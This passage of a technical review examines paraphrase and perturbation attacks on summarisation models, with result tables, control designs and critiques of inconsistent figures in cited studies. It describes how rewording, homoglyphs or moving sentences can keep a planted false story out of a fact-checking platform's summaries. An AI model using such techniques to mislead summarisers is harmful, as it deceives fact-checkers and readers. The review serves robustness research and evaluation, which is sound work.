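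The sources were thousands of words long, so most of the metrics couldn't process them whole. Mujahid and colleagues therefore scored each summary sentence against the source passages most similar to it and kept the highest score. They averaged these scores to get the summary's score.

The largest shifts from paraphrasing were in the legal summaries, where the average scores were:

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Synonyms | Simplified | Unrelated source sentence added |
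|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Paraphrasing cut the average AlignScore by 27% and the average SummaC-Conv score by 36%, although it was supposed to leave the facts unchanged. On the other two collections, it changed no metric's average by more than 0.04. These averages understate how much individual scores changed, because increases for some summaries cancel out decreases for others.

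No human checked the edits, but an entailment model labelled only 0.4% of the sentences in the paraphrased legal summaries as contradicting the originals, so the results for paraphrasing look fairly reliable. The results for another edit, which was meant to add negations without changing the meaning, look less reliable. On the legal summaries, this edit lowered MiniCheck's score from 0.84 to 0.40 and UniEval's from 0.82 to 0.39. Mujahid and colleagues treat these drops as a weakness of the metrics, but the entailment model labelled 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradictions, depending on the collection. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a sentence can look contradictory by itself while the whole summary keeps its meaning. Their published example doesn't support this, because it changes a statement that certain models "learn from observations of fluid dynamics" to say that they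 do not, and a metric should give that edit a low score.

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) had already reported similar problems with short documents. The study compared how metric scores responded to harmless edits and to corrections, using pairs of summaries in which a person had fixed a factual error. Some metrics' scores changed more after the harmless edits than after the corrections, and adding empty phrases raised several scores. A prompted GPT-4o-mini gave the most stable judgements, but it sometimes relied on prior knowledge. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it preferred the unsupported summary to the supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

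A paraphrase attack changes the source as well as the summary, so the tester should score both summaries against both versions of the article. The first summary's text stays the same, so any difference between its two scores comes from the metric's reaction to the new wording or from a fact that the rewriter altered. If the second summary agrees with the reworded article but not with the original, the rewriter probably introduced the error.

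### Human ratings

Readers can judge what the automatic scores miss if they are asked precise questions. Michel and colleagues' six-point scale adapts well to comparing two summaries because it separates important differences from minor ones. A 2 means some key information differs, and a 3 means the key information is the same but the details differ.

That scale measures change, but not whether the change made the summary worse. To measure that, people have to read the article and judge each summary separately for accuracy and for coverage of the main points. Askari and colleagues asked their annotators whether a summary was "faithful to the article or not (on topic)", which combines two questions, because a summary can be on topic and still be false.

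Raters shouldn't know which summary came from the reworded article, and they shouldn't treat the human reference as the ideal summary. In *References Matter*, three annotators generally rated summaries written by language models above those written by people, so a summary that moves away from the reference may have improved.

### Controls

Even a perfect measure would only show that the summary had changed, not why. Four controls deal with the main alternative explanations:

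| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Summarise the unedited article twice (the rerun baseline) | The target's summaries vary this much anyway |
| Reword the same number of randomly chosen sentences | Rewording any part of the article would do as much |
| Delete the sentences that the attack reworded | The summary stayed the same only because it never used those sentences |
| Run a paired significance test | The result is an accident of which articles were in the sample |

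**The rerun baseline** is necessary even with the temperature at zero. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 runs of a large model at that setting produced 80 different outputs, because the way a server groups requests can affect the result. Variation also needs to be measured separately for each article. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* generated 100 summaries of one CNN/Daily Mail article with the same prompt and settings, and their BERTScores ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Comparing one summary of that article from before an attack with one from after could show a large fall or gain in score by chance.

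The baseline has to use the same measure as the attack. Askari and colleagues found that rerunning the same articles barely moved average ROUGE for most models, but an average can stay still while every summary changes, because gains and losses cancel. To measure how much the text changes, the tester can produce several summaries of the original article $x$ and several of the reworded article $x'$, and compute

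$$\Delta(x)=\bar d(x,x')-\tfrac12\big[\bar d(x,x)+\bar d(x',x')\big].$$

Here $\bar d(x,x')$ is the average difference between a summary of $x$ and a summary of $x'$. The other two terms are the average differences between separate summaries of the same version. If rewording has no effect, $\Delta$ should be close to zero, however much the summariser's output varies for the same text.

Some older summarisers give identical output every time, so the baseline is zero. For these, a more informative comparison is how much the summary changes after an edit no reader would care about, such as removing a comma.

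The tester should match the random sentences to the chosen ones in position and length where possible, and check that the rewriter changed the wording of both sets by a similar amount. Position matters especially in news articles, where a random sentence from the end is a poor comparison for a chosen one near the beginning. Askari and colleagues matched only the number of sentences.

Deleting the targeted sentences, as Li and Liu also do in their study, gives a baseline for judging the effect of rewording them. If rewording lowers the score by 3 points and deletion lowers it by 15, the summariser is still using most of the content in the reworded sentences. If the two drops are about the same, either the summariser has stopped using those sentences or the rewriter has removed their content, and the meaning checks should show which. If deletion doesn't lower the score, the attack targeted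 the wrong sentences, and a stable summary is no evidence of robustness.

**The paired test** works with the change in each article's score, $\delta_i=q_i-q_i'$, instead of comparing two overall averages. With $N$ articles, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the average fall is

$$\bar\delta\pm1.96\,\frac{s_\delta}{\sqrt N},$$

where $s_\delta$ is the standard deviation of the changes. If $s_\delta$ is 10 ROUGE points, the margin is about 2 points with 100 articles and 0.6 with 1,000. An average fall of 1 point would be convincing in the larger test but not in the smaller one.

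Pairing each article with its own paraphrase removes the variation that arises because some articles are harder to summarise than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance. Averaging scores over several summaries of each version reduces the noise further. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives an example with two models and 164 programming problems. The difference needed for a significant result fell from 11 percentage points without pairing or averaging to between 2 and 4 with both.

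A permutation test does the same job without assuming a particular distribution. For each article, the program randomly swaps the "before" and "after" scores or leaves them alone, then recalculates the average fall across all articles. It repeats this thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled averages at least as large as the observed one. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) uses such tests to compare summarisation metrics.

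Paraphrased versions of the same article aren't independent, so counting them separately makes the result look more certain than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) solves the same problem for paraphrased questions by resampling whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together. Testers of summarisers can resample whole articles in the same way.

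A statistically significant fall in ROUGE shows only that the score really fell, so it can still be the Ebola effect repeated over a thousand articles. A non-significant fall doesn't prove that the summariser is robust either, because the sample may have been too small. To support a claim of robustness, the tester should decide beforehand how large a fall would matter and show that the whole confidence interval for the fall lies below that size.

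## Results of the importance-ranked attack on PEGASUS, T5 and BART

Li and Liu tested their attack on PEGASUS with 1,000 XSum articles. They combined three ways of ranking an article's sentences with three ways of editing the top 20%, up to five sentences. Their main ranking uses the leave-one-out method on PEGASUS itself. The other two rankings don't use PEGASUS. One uses TF-IDF weights, and the other, TextRank, favours sentences that resemble many others in the article.

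The table gives the average fall in ROUGE F1, in points out of 100. The figures in brackets are the average similarity between the edited and original sentences, based on word vectors.

| Ranking | Deletion | Paraphrase | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 17.8 | 18.4 (72.8) | 14.3 (75.8) |
| TF-IDF | 13.2 | 13.3 (67.8) | 10.3 (68.2) |
| TextRank | 12.9 | 12.0 (71.5) | 11.3 (76.5) |

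Li and Liu don't state which version of ROUGE they used, but Li's later thesis uses ROUGE-1 as its main measure. PEGASUS normally has a ROUGE-1 score of about 47 on XSum, so a fall of 18.4 points would cut its score by 39%, to about 29. That is below the 30.8 that PEGASUS's developers got from a smaller model with no pre-training.

This is a large effect for rewording about four sentences out of 19. When Askari and colleagues reworded three sentences per XSum article, ROUGE-1 fell by 3.1%, and the word-swapping test in *Precisely the Point* cut BART's ROUGE-L by 8.75%. Those studies used other targets and rewriters, and neither chose sentences by how much deleting them hurts the summary. But the ranking can't explain the whole gap, because PEGASUS still lost 12.0 points, or about 25%, when the paraphrased sentences were chosen with TextRank, which doesn't use the target.

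The PEGASUS ranking worked better than the other two. It beat the next best by 5.1 points for paraphrasing, 4.6 for deletion and 3.0 for back-translation, which is probably too much to be chance in a sample of 1,000. Some of this lead is to be expected, though, because the ranking is based on the same score and reference summaries later used to measure the damage.

Li and Liu claim more in their abstract than they report in the paper. They say the attack has "the highest success rate and the lowest sentence substitution rate", but they never define what counts as a success on a single article, and every version of the attack edits the same share of sentences. Their conclusion also refers to two datasets, but they report results only for XSum.

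### Why paraphrasing did as much damage as deletion

Under all three rankings, paraphrasing a set of sentences did almost exactly as much harm as removing them. Taken at face value, this means that PEGASUS got nothing useful from a reworded sentence. The result is even stranger with the PEGASUS ranking, which picks the sentences whose deletion does the most harm and so should have made deletion more harmful than paraphrasing.

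Deletion unsurprisingly makes the summaries worse. In *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, Xu and Durrett (2021) gave BART one sentence of an article at a time and checked whether it would still predict the same summary words. On XSum, for half of the words, a single sentence was enough to give BART's original choice a probability of at least 0.96. Removing the few sentences that matter is therefore bound to change the summary, whereas a faithful paraphrase leaves their facts in the article.

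PEGASUS may really be that fragile. It may identify an important sentence partly by its phrasing, and draw on other sentences when the phrasing changes. But there are at least three other explanations, and the experiment can't rule out any of them.

Li and Liu didn't filter the paraphrases, so they may have lost facts from the originals. The similarity score of 72.8 is hard to interpret because they don't report what a good paraphrase or an unrelated sentence would score on the same scale. Back-translation stayed closer to the originals and did less damage under every ranking. This is consistent with lost meaning causing part of the fall, but a smaller change in wording would produce the same pattern.

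ROUGE itself may account for some of the damage, as in the Ebola example, if PEGASUS copied the new wording into its summaries.

The choice of articles could also matter, because all 1,000 came from XSum's training split, whose articles and reference summaries PEGASUS normally learns from. If PEGASUS had partly memorised those summaries, any edit that made an article less like the training version could disrupt its recall, and paraphrasing and deletion would then do similar damage. Xu and Durrett found signs of such memorisation in BART even on XSum articles outside the training split, where about 2.1% of its word choices seemed to come from training summaries. *FactPEGASUS* (2022) notes that some reference summaries contain invented details, so a more factual summary can score lower. If an edit made PEGASUS drop a memorised invention, the summary's ROUGE score would fall even though the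 summary had become more accurate.

Running the attack on the test split would have addressed memorisation. Li and Liu also give no random-sentence control or rerun baseline. They don't report their decoding settings, but if they used beam search, as PEGASUS's developers did, the missing baseline matters less because the same article should produce the same summary each time.

A human check of the reference summaries would also have helped. For *Evaluating Robustness of Dialogue Summarization Models* (2023), annotators read 480 edited dialogues and judged that the original reference summary still fitted in 97.5% of cases. The same check would suit a paraphrase attack, because a fall in ROUGE means little if the reference no longer fits the article.

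### The larger experiment in Li's thesis

Li extended the work to five datasets and three targets. WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles, joined the four datasets described earlier. Li also compared the paraphrase attack with four older ones:

- **AdSent** adds a distracting sentence to the text.
- **UAT** adds a fixed string of words that causes errors on many different inputs.
- **HotFlip** uses the model's gradients to find harmful character or word swaps.
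- **TextFooler** is the synonym-swapping attack discussed earlier.

Researchers designed these attacks mainly for classifiers and question-answering systems, and Li's chapter doesn't explain how they were adapted to summarisers. The table shows the reported falls in ROUGE-1, with the strongest of the four older attacks in brackets:

| Dataset | PEGASUS | T5 | BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 31.61 (27.89) | 32.01 (30.97) | 33.14 (25.48) |
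| CNN/Daily Mail | 22.71 (22.15) | 27.43 (25.12) | 30.87 (24.58) |
| WikiHow | 26.34 (25.12) | 26.93 (24.78) | 29.43 (24.75) |
| Multi-News | 28.34 (26.89) | 28.13 (25.92) | 31.78 (25.34) |
| Reddit TIFU | 27.12 (25.34) | 26.92 (24.31) | 28.78 (23.67) |

The paraphrase attack did the most damage in all 15 comparisons, but often by a narrow margin. TextFooler came second in every case except T5 on XSum, where UAT did. On PEGASUS, TextFooler did 88% as much damage as paraphrasing on XSum and 98% as much on CNN/Daily Mail, although Li repeats the earlier claim that word substitution has little effect on summarisers. BART had the largest fall from paraphrasing on every dataset, so Li's description of it as more resilient may refer only to some of the older attacks.

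The damage levels off when the attack targets more than 20% of sentences, and the five-sentence limit may partly explain this. The levelling off means little even for XSum, because going from 20% to 30% adds only about one sentence to an average article before the limit applies.

### Numbers that don't fit together

The thesis gives two different results for what looks like the same experiment. In the main comparison, the paraphrase attack on PEGASUS with XSum lowers ROUGE-1 by 31.61. In the comparison of ranking methods, which repeats the 2023 figures, it lowers ROUGE by 18.4. Both tables give a similarity of 72.8. Li describes both experiments as using 1,000 articles and the same basic settings, but the sample comes from the training split in one description and the test set in the other.

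Different versions of ROUGE might explain part of the gap, since the 2023 paper used F1 and the thesis gives the formula for recall. But Li doesn't say that the two tables use different versions, and the thesis's unattacked score of 47.60 matches a published F1 score.

A fall of 31.61 from 47.60 would leave PEGASUS with a score of 15.99. Copying the first three sentences of an XSum article scored slightly higher in the BART paper, at 16.3.

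The unattacked scores have a more serious problem. Here they are beside the scores that PEGASUS's developers published for the final version of their model. The last two columns compare the reported fall in ROUGE-2 with the developers' unattacked ROUGE-2:

| Dataset | ROUGE-1 in thesis | ROUGE-1, developers | Difference | Reported fall in ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-2, developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 47.60 | 47.60 | 0.00 | 28.09 | 24.83 |
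| CNN/Daily Mail | 64.16 | 44.16 | 20.00 | 19.34 | 21.56 |
| WikiHow | 66.39 | 46.39 | 20.00 | 24.12 | 22.12 |
| Multi-News | 67.65 | 47.65 | 20.00 | 26.12 | 18.75 |
| Reddit TIFU | 57.99 | 27.99 | 30.00 | 24.89 | 9.81 |

Four of the five ROUGE-1 scores are higher than the developers' by exactly 20 or 30 points. A new measurement would match the last three digits of a published score about one time in a thousand, so four matches can't reasonably be a coincidence. The scores were probably copied from the published results with the first digit changed. The thesis doesn't explain the difference, and the numbers alone can't show how it arose.

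The error affects how plausible the attack looks. A fall of 27.12 on Reddit TIFU leaves PEGASUS with 30.87 if it started at 57.99, but only 0.87 if it started at the published 27.99. A score of 0.87 would mean that the summaries shared almost no words with the references.

The ROUGE-2 results are worse still, because on four of the five datasets the reported fall is larger than the entire published score. PEGASUS may have done better than usual on Li's sample if the sample came from the training data, but on Reddit TIFU it would have needed at least two and a half times its published score for the reported fall to be possible.

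The tables might show scores after the attack instead of falls, but the figures fit that reading poorly. Li's discussion partly supports it, since Li praises the attack's high ROUGE scores as a sign that its examples "maintain high summarization quality". But the paraphrase attack would then be the weakest of the five, because it has the highest scores. PEGASUS's ROUGE-2 on XSum would have risen from 24.83 to 28.09 under attack. And for AdSent and UAT on XSum, ROUGE-2 would be higher than ROUGE-1, which is practically impossible for an average over many summaries, because matching a pair of words is harder than matching one.

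Li reports similarity scores of 60 to 69 between original and edited sentences. These scores should be close to 100 if AdSent was used in its original form, which leaves every existing sentence unchanged.

The larger tables therefore can't be used to judge how much damage paraphrasing does or which of the three target models is most robust. The 2023 results don't have these contradictions, but they still have the design weaknesses described above.

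### The Viking burial site

Li's most striking example is the short news text about a Viking burial site, in which the rewriter changed one sentence out of five:

| | Original | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded sentence | Archaeologists discovered the site | The site "has been uncovered by archaeologists" |
| Contents | Weapons, jewellery and a "preserved" longship | Weapons, jewellery and a "well-preserved" longship |
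| Date | 10th century | 10th century |
| End of PEGASUS's summary | "offering insights into Norse history" | "with some researchers warning it could be cursed" |

This is much better evidence than the Lake Enigma example because the paraphrase is nearly faithful. The original leaves it slightly unclear whether the date refers to the site or the longship, and the paraphrase applies it to the site, but this difference has nothing to do with the curse.

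Li concludes that the attack "actively induces the model to fabricate emotionally charged content". The example shows that a nearly harmless rewording can precede a false summary, but not how often that happens. Li doesn't say how the two published examples were chosen or which dataset they came from. The text is much shorter than an average XSum article, and its American spelling makes the BBC an unlikely source.

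Summarisers also invent things without being attacked. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), annotators marked content in one-sentence summaries that the article didn't support. Among four older abstractive systems, even the one that added the least outside information did so in 63.3% of its summaries. Some of those additions were true, and PEGASUS is a stronger model, but the base rate is clearly not zero. To show that paraphrasing causes inventions, a tester would have to count unsupported claims before and after the attack across the whole sample. If 100 summaries gained an unsupported claim and 95 lost one, the Viking curse would illustrate the summariser's general unreliability rather than an effect of paraphrasing.

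### An Indonesian study and later attacks

Hilmi (2025), in *IndoSum-Attacker*, tested BART and its multilingual relative mBART on IndoSum, a collection of Indonesian news articles. The study compared back-translation with four simpler edits: replacing words with synonyms, and inserting, deleting or swapping words at random. Back-translation did the most damage. With half of the text modified, the ROUGE-L scores were:

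| Target | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.532 | 0.491 | 7.7% |
| mBART | 0.791 | 0.674 | 14.8% |

Back-translation did the least damage in Li and Liu's experiment, but they compared it with deleting or paraphrasing whole sentences, so the two rankings don't conflict. The size of the effect is harder to reconcile. BART's score fell by 7.7% when Hilmi modified half of the text, whereas PEGASUS's fell by around 30% when Li and Liu back-translated about a fifth of each article. The languages, targets and versions of ROUGE differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the gap is another reason to treat the larger figure with caution.

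Hilmi concludes that BART is more robust than mBART. mBART's score did fall more, but it was still far higher after the attack than BART's was before it. mBART's ROUGE-L of 0.791 before the attack suggests that its summaries follow the references almost word for word, perhaps because the summaries and references both copy heavily from the article. If so, back-translation would lower the score simply by changing the words available to copy, and mBART's score would have further to fall.

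Hilmi cites Li and Liu but doesn't repeat their experiment, and no independent replication appears to exist. The nearest later attack on the same three models is by Thota and Nilizadeh, who choose sentences by position instead of importance. Outside summarisation, Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, uses the scores of earlier paraphrases to guide new ones, aiming to make language models review scientific papers more favourably. Kaneko also had people check whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, which Li and Liu did not.

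A replication could start from the code Li and Liu link to. Running that code on XSum's test split, with filtered paraphrases and with randomly chosen sentences as a control, would show how much of the 18.4-point fall remains.

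## Results when the opening sentences are reworded

Thota and Nilizadeh also attacked BART, T5 and PEGASUS, but they mainly measured whether the summary still contained the sentences they had edited, which were always the opening sentences of the first document in a set. When they paraphrased these sentences, the three older models usually left them out of the summary, while three chatbots usually kept them. The chatbot results are easier to believe, because the older models dropped the opening sentences about as often after a simple spelling mistake.

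### The fact-checking scenario

The attack is meant for someone who has planted a false story in several news outlets and wants to keep it out of a fact-checking platform's summaries, so that the platform never debunks it.

The experiment covers only part of this scenario. It used ordinary news and scientific abstracts, with no invented stories and no fact-checking system. It tested edits to only the first document in each set, but a real attacker couldn't choose the order in which a platform lists its documents. If several outlets carried the claim, the summariser could also take it from one of the others. An attacker who writes the story also has no existing sentence to paraphrase, and could put the claim further down instead.

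### Evidence for lead bias

Thota and Nilizadeh edit the opening because earlier studies had found lead bias in news summarisers. *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (2019) cites a study of extractive summarisers in which up to 58% of the selected sentences came from the lead. Training the models on articles with shuffled sentences made them considerably worse, but only on news.

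A sentence's position can matter almost as much as its content. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) cites an extractive model that scored 40.08 on ROUGE-1 when given only sentence positions, compared with 41.31 for the full model. According to *Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* (2019), most models do much worse when a random sentence appears at the top of the article.

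The bias looks weaker in language models. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the average similarity between summary and source was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning of the text, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle, and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end.

Thota and Nilizadeh write that they confirmed lead bias in their three models, but they omit the figures "for brevity". The *Framework of Adversarial Perturbations* page on their project website, Robustsumm, says only that an attacker can check for the bias by using cosine similarity to compare summaries with sections of the documents.

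### The experiment

The documents came from Multi-News and Multi-XScience. The task in Multi-XScience is to write a paper's related-work section from its abstract and the articles it cites. Thota and Nilizadeh cut each Multi-XScience input to two or three abstracts. They fine-tuned BART-large, T5-small and PEGASUS-large on 2,000 examples from each collection, with inputs of up to 1,024 tokens. The chatbots were GPT-3.5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

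They tried eleven edits, one at a time, including paraphrasing, typing errors, synonyms, deleted words, and homoglyphs, which are characters that look like ordinary letters but have different codes. One further edit moved a sentence from the top of a document to the bottom, and another moved the first document to the end of the set.

Let $e_i$ be 1 if the edited sentences are absent from the summary of document set $i$, and 0 if they are present. Over $N$ sets, the inclusion rate is

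$$I=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i.$$

The rate needs no reference summary, but it doesn't measure whether the summary got worse.

Here are the inclusion rates before and after paraphrasing:

| Target | Multi-News | Multi-XScience |
|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 87.4% → 13.77% | 73.25% → 14.97% |
| T5-small | 82.6% → 26.55% | 69.2% → 35.2% |
| PEGASUS-large | 82.7% → 24.53% | 71.54% → 18.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.7% → 83.5% | 90.2% → 76.31% |
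| Claude Sonnet | 91.45% → 87.9% | 87.65% → 80.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 94.93% → 75.83% | 92.4% → 70.82% |

On Multi-News, the older models lost 56 to 74 percentage points and the chatbots lost 4 to 19. Even Claude's small fall is probably larger than sampling error, which would be about 2 points either way with 2,000 document sets. The paper's appendix describes chatbot tests on Multi-News only, so it's unclear how Thota and Nilizadeh ran the chatbots on Multi-XScience.

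BART's result on Multi-News is uncertain because the paper's text and table differ. In the text, Thota and Nilizadeh give 20.2% for paraphrasing, 13.77% for homoglyphs and 11.63% for moving a sentence. Their table gives 13.77% for paraphrasing, 11.63% for homoglyphs and 20.2% for moving a sentence. The project's main page, Robustsumm's *Attacks Against Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, gives the same figures as the text.

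Either the text or the table could be right about BART on Multi-News. For the other five models on that dataset, the rate was highest after paraphrasing and lowest after moving a sentence, which fits the text. But in the table, BART's results for the three edits follow the same order on Multi-XScience as on Multi-News. BART's rate falls by at least 67 points in both versions, so the discrepancy hardly affects the size of the result.

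### Rewording compared with moving

The other edits put the paraphrase results in context. These are the inclusion rates on Multi-News, using the table's version for BART:

| Target | No edit | Letters swapped | Synonyms | Paraphrase | Sentence moved to the end | First document moved to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 87.4% | 26.7% | 36.2% | 13.8% | 20.2% | 10.9% |
| T5-small | 82.6% | 25.9% | 43.6% | 26.6% | 15.4% | 9.2% |
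| PEGASUS-large | 82.7% | 27.2% | 38.6% | 24.5% | 12.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.7% | 91.5% | 87.3% | 83.5% | 28.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 91.5% | 91.2% | 90.2% | 87.9% | 34.6% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 94.9% | 92.8% | 89.3% | 75.8% | 16.4% | 11.9% |

Position mattered far more than wording for the chatbots. GPT-3.5 lost 64 points when the sentence was moved, seven times as many as when it was paraphrased. Moving the sentence had 16 times the effect of paraphrasing it for Claude, and four times the effect for Gemini. An attacker who wanted to hide a claim from these chatbots would do much better to move it deeper into the document than to reword it.

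A summariser that leaves out a sentence after someone moves it to the bottom of a news article isn't necessarily making a mistake, because the move changes the emphasis. The order of separate articles in a set usually means nothing, so the falls in the last column are harder to justify.

Those falls are also surprisingly large. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion in all six possible orders. The summaries were closest to whichever article came first, but only by 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore, and the differences on ROUGE-L and SummaC were not significant. Ma also cites earlier work that found only mild lead bias in GPT-3.5. Ma's experiment isn't directly comparable with the one that produced those falls, because Ma used a newer Gemini, asked it to represent all sides fairly,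 and compared summaries with whole articles. Still, Ma's results give little reason to expect a current model to ignore an article because it comes last.

The project website also describes the two moves differently, with "sentence_reorder" shuffling the words within a sentence and "document_reorder" shuffling the sentences within a document. If that is what Thota and Nilizadeh ran, the second-to-last column measures the effect of scrambling words within sentences, not the effect of position. The last column would still measure the effect of position, but within an article.

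Replacing words in the opening with lookalike characters (homoglyphs) cut the inclusion rate to 36.6% for GPT-3.5, 64.7% for Claude and 32.9% for Gemini. It was the only kind of edit that sharply lowered the chatbots' inclusion rates without moving any text. Readers would probably not notice the change, but the model receives different tokens.

### Why the older models' results are doubtful

Lead bias explains why the older models included the opening so often before the attack, but not why they dropped it after a paraphrase. The reworded sentence was still the first sentence of the first document, so a model that chooses sentences mostly by position should have kept it, as the chatbots did. For the older models, paraphrasing the opening did roughly as much harm as moving it to the end.

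Nearly every edit had a similar effect on the older models. On Multi-News, inclusion rates were between 9% and 27% after all ten edits other than synonym replacement, whether the edit changed a few letters or rewrote whole sentences. Swapping two adjacent letters lowered the rate more than replacing words with synonyms, even though a synonym can change the meaning.

This pattern could be real, because a misspelt word breaks into unfamiliar tokens, and Thota and Nilizadeh misspelt only important words that also appeared in the summary. But it could also come from how they decided whether a sentence was present. If they looked for the exact text of the edited sentence, and BART corrected "Wieer" to "Weier", the sentence would count as excluded even though all its content was there. A paraphrased opening would also count as excluded if the summary reworded it.

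Neither the paper nor the project website states the matching rule, and the available clues point in different directions:

- **The published examples suggest a loose rule.** One article opens with a long sentence about Russian hospitality and a request that people in Samara shower in pairs. The summary begins "Samara residents asked to shower in pairs to save water for visiting fans." Thota and Nilizadeh treat this as containing the opening sentence, although the wording is very different.
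- **The chatbots' scores do too.** They rarely copy whole sentences, so an exact match could hardly have produced inclusion rates above 90%.
- **The results for moved documents suggest a stricter rule.** Articles in a Multi-News set cover the same story, so the main fact often appears in several of them. A very loose rule would still find that fact in the summary after the first article had moved to the end, but GPT-3.5's rate fell to 21.7%.

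The unit of counting is unclear as well. By the formula, each document set counts as 0 or 1, but Gemini's 75.83% would be 1,516.6 of the 2,000 sets. Either the sample was a different size, or Thota and Nilizadeh counted individual sentences. They also don't specify how they score a summary that includes one of the edited sentences and omits another.

A tester can check the measure without running any attack by comparing the summaries of the unedited documents with the edited sentences. Swapping two letters in a sentence shouldn't affect whether an existing summary contains its content, so BART's inclusion rate should stay near 87.4%. If it fell towards 26.7%, the matching rule would be responsible.

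People could also read a sample of the summaries. In *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization*, Suhara and Alikaniotis (2024) studied how to trace a summary back to its source sentences, and annotated the source sentences behind PEGASUS summaries by hand. Annotating even 100 of BART's supposed exclusions this way would show whether the content was really missing.

The quality of the paraphrases is also unknown, because Thota and Nilizadeh don't name the rewriter or report checking its output, and they publish only one paraphrase, the sentence about Anissa Weier. But if all six models received the same paraphrases, bad rewriting can't be the main cause of the older models' results, because the chatbots still included most of the reworded openings.

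The experiment also didn't test rewording a sentence from the middle of a document, so it can't show that openings are especially vulnerable.

### The ROUGE scores

Thota and Nilizadeh also report ROUGE-1 for the three older models, here on a scale from 0 to 1. After paraphrasing, the scores changed as follows:

| Target | Multi-News | Multi-XScience |
|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 0.325 → 0.240 (−26%) | 0.300 → 0.210 (−30%) |
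| T5-small | 0.410 → 0.290 (−29%) | 0.390 → 0.310 (−21%) |
| PEGASUS-large | 0.370 → 0.230 (−38%) | 0.350 → 0.270 (−23%) |

These are large falls for rewording two or three sentences, but paraphrasing was still one of the mildest edits by this measure. Swapping letters lowered the scores by 35% to 51%. For BART on Multi-News, paraphrasing removed the opening more often than swapping letters did but lowered ROUGE less.

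The starting scores are also odd. T5-small is by far the smallest of the three models but scores highest on both collections. PEGASUS scores 0.370 on Multi-News, well below the 0.477 its developers reported, although the small training set and short inputs may explain the gap.

The appendix has a more serious problem. It gives separate ROUGE-1 scores for summaries that kept the edited opening, one for each of the 66 combinations of model, collection and edit. Every score equals the corresponding overall score minus exactly 0.03 for character and word edits, or exactly 0.12 for sentence and document edits. Real measurements would not differ by the same amount every time. For T5 on Multi-News with the first document moved, the subtraction gives a score of 0, which would mean that the summaries shared no words with their references.

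Thota and Nilizadeh don't explain the pattern. The appendix scores look as if someone calculated them from the overall scores, so they can't be used as evidence. The overall scores may still be genuine, but the experiment needs an independent rerun before anyone relies on them.

### A follow-up with newer models

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, applied the same kinds of edits to opening sentences in tests of nine models, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 and Mistral 7B. Their measure was the relative rise in the exclusion rate. If $E$ is the share of opening sentences missing from the summaries before the edits and $E'$ the share missing afterwards, the measure is

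$$\frac{E'-E}{E}.$$

The average for untampered models was 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The edits therefore made the models leave out opening sentences about four times as often. This average covers eleven edits and six datasets, with no separate figure for paraphrasing. The follow-up doesn't state the matching rule either.

The new measure also exaggerates the fragility of models that rarely exclude the original opening. In the 2024 results for paraphrasing on Multi-News, Gemini's exclusion rate rose from 5.07% to 24.17%, a relative rise of 3.8, while T5's rose from 17.4% to 73.45%, a relative rise of 3.2. Gemini therefore looks more fragile than T5 by this measure, although it still included the reworded opening about three times as often.

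## Results on instruction-following language models

BART, T5 and PEGASUS learn to summarise from a dataset's reference summaries, whereas an instruction-following language model is given only a prompt. Askari and colleagues ran the fullest test of how such models respond to rewording. Their study appeared in a conference volume in April 2025, but the four models it tested date from 2023: GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, Llama-2-13B from Meta, Mistral-7B from Mistral AI, and Dolly-v2-7B, which Databricks tuned on 15,000 instructions from its employees.

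The method, relevance paraphrasing, used Llama-2 to reword the source sentence closest to each sentence of the reference summary. The test sets contained 11,490 CNN/Daily Mail articles, 11,334 XSum articles, 4,214 Reddit posts and 1,000 News articles.

Askari and colleagues asked the models for three sentences on CNN/Daily Mail and one sentence on the other datasets, but the models often wrote more. Llama-2 followed the length instruction exactly in only 46% of its summaries of the original articles. When a summary was too long, Askari and colleagues kept a random selection of its sentences, which makes single scores noisy. This could also bias the comparison if rewording changed how often a model wrote too much, and they don't give the compliance rate for the reworded articles.

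### The falls in ROUGE

Askari and colleagues ran the same test on fine-tuned versions of BART and PEGASUS. Each cell gives the percentage change in ROUGE-1 and then in ROUGE-2:

| Target | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | News | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
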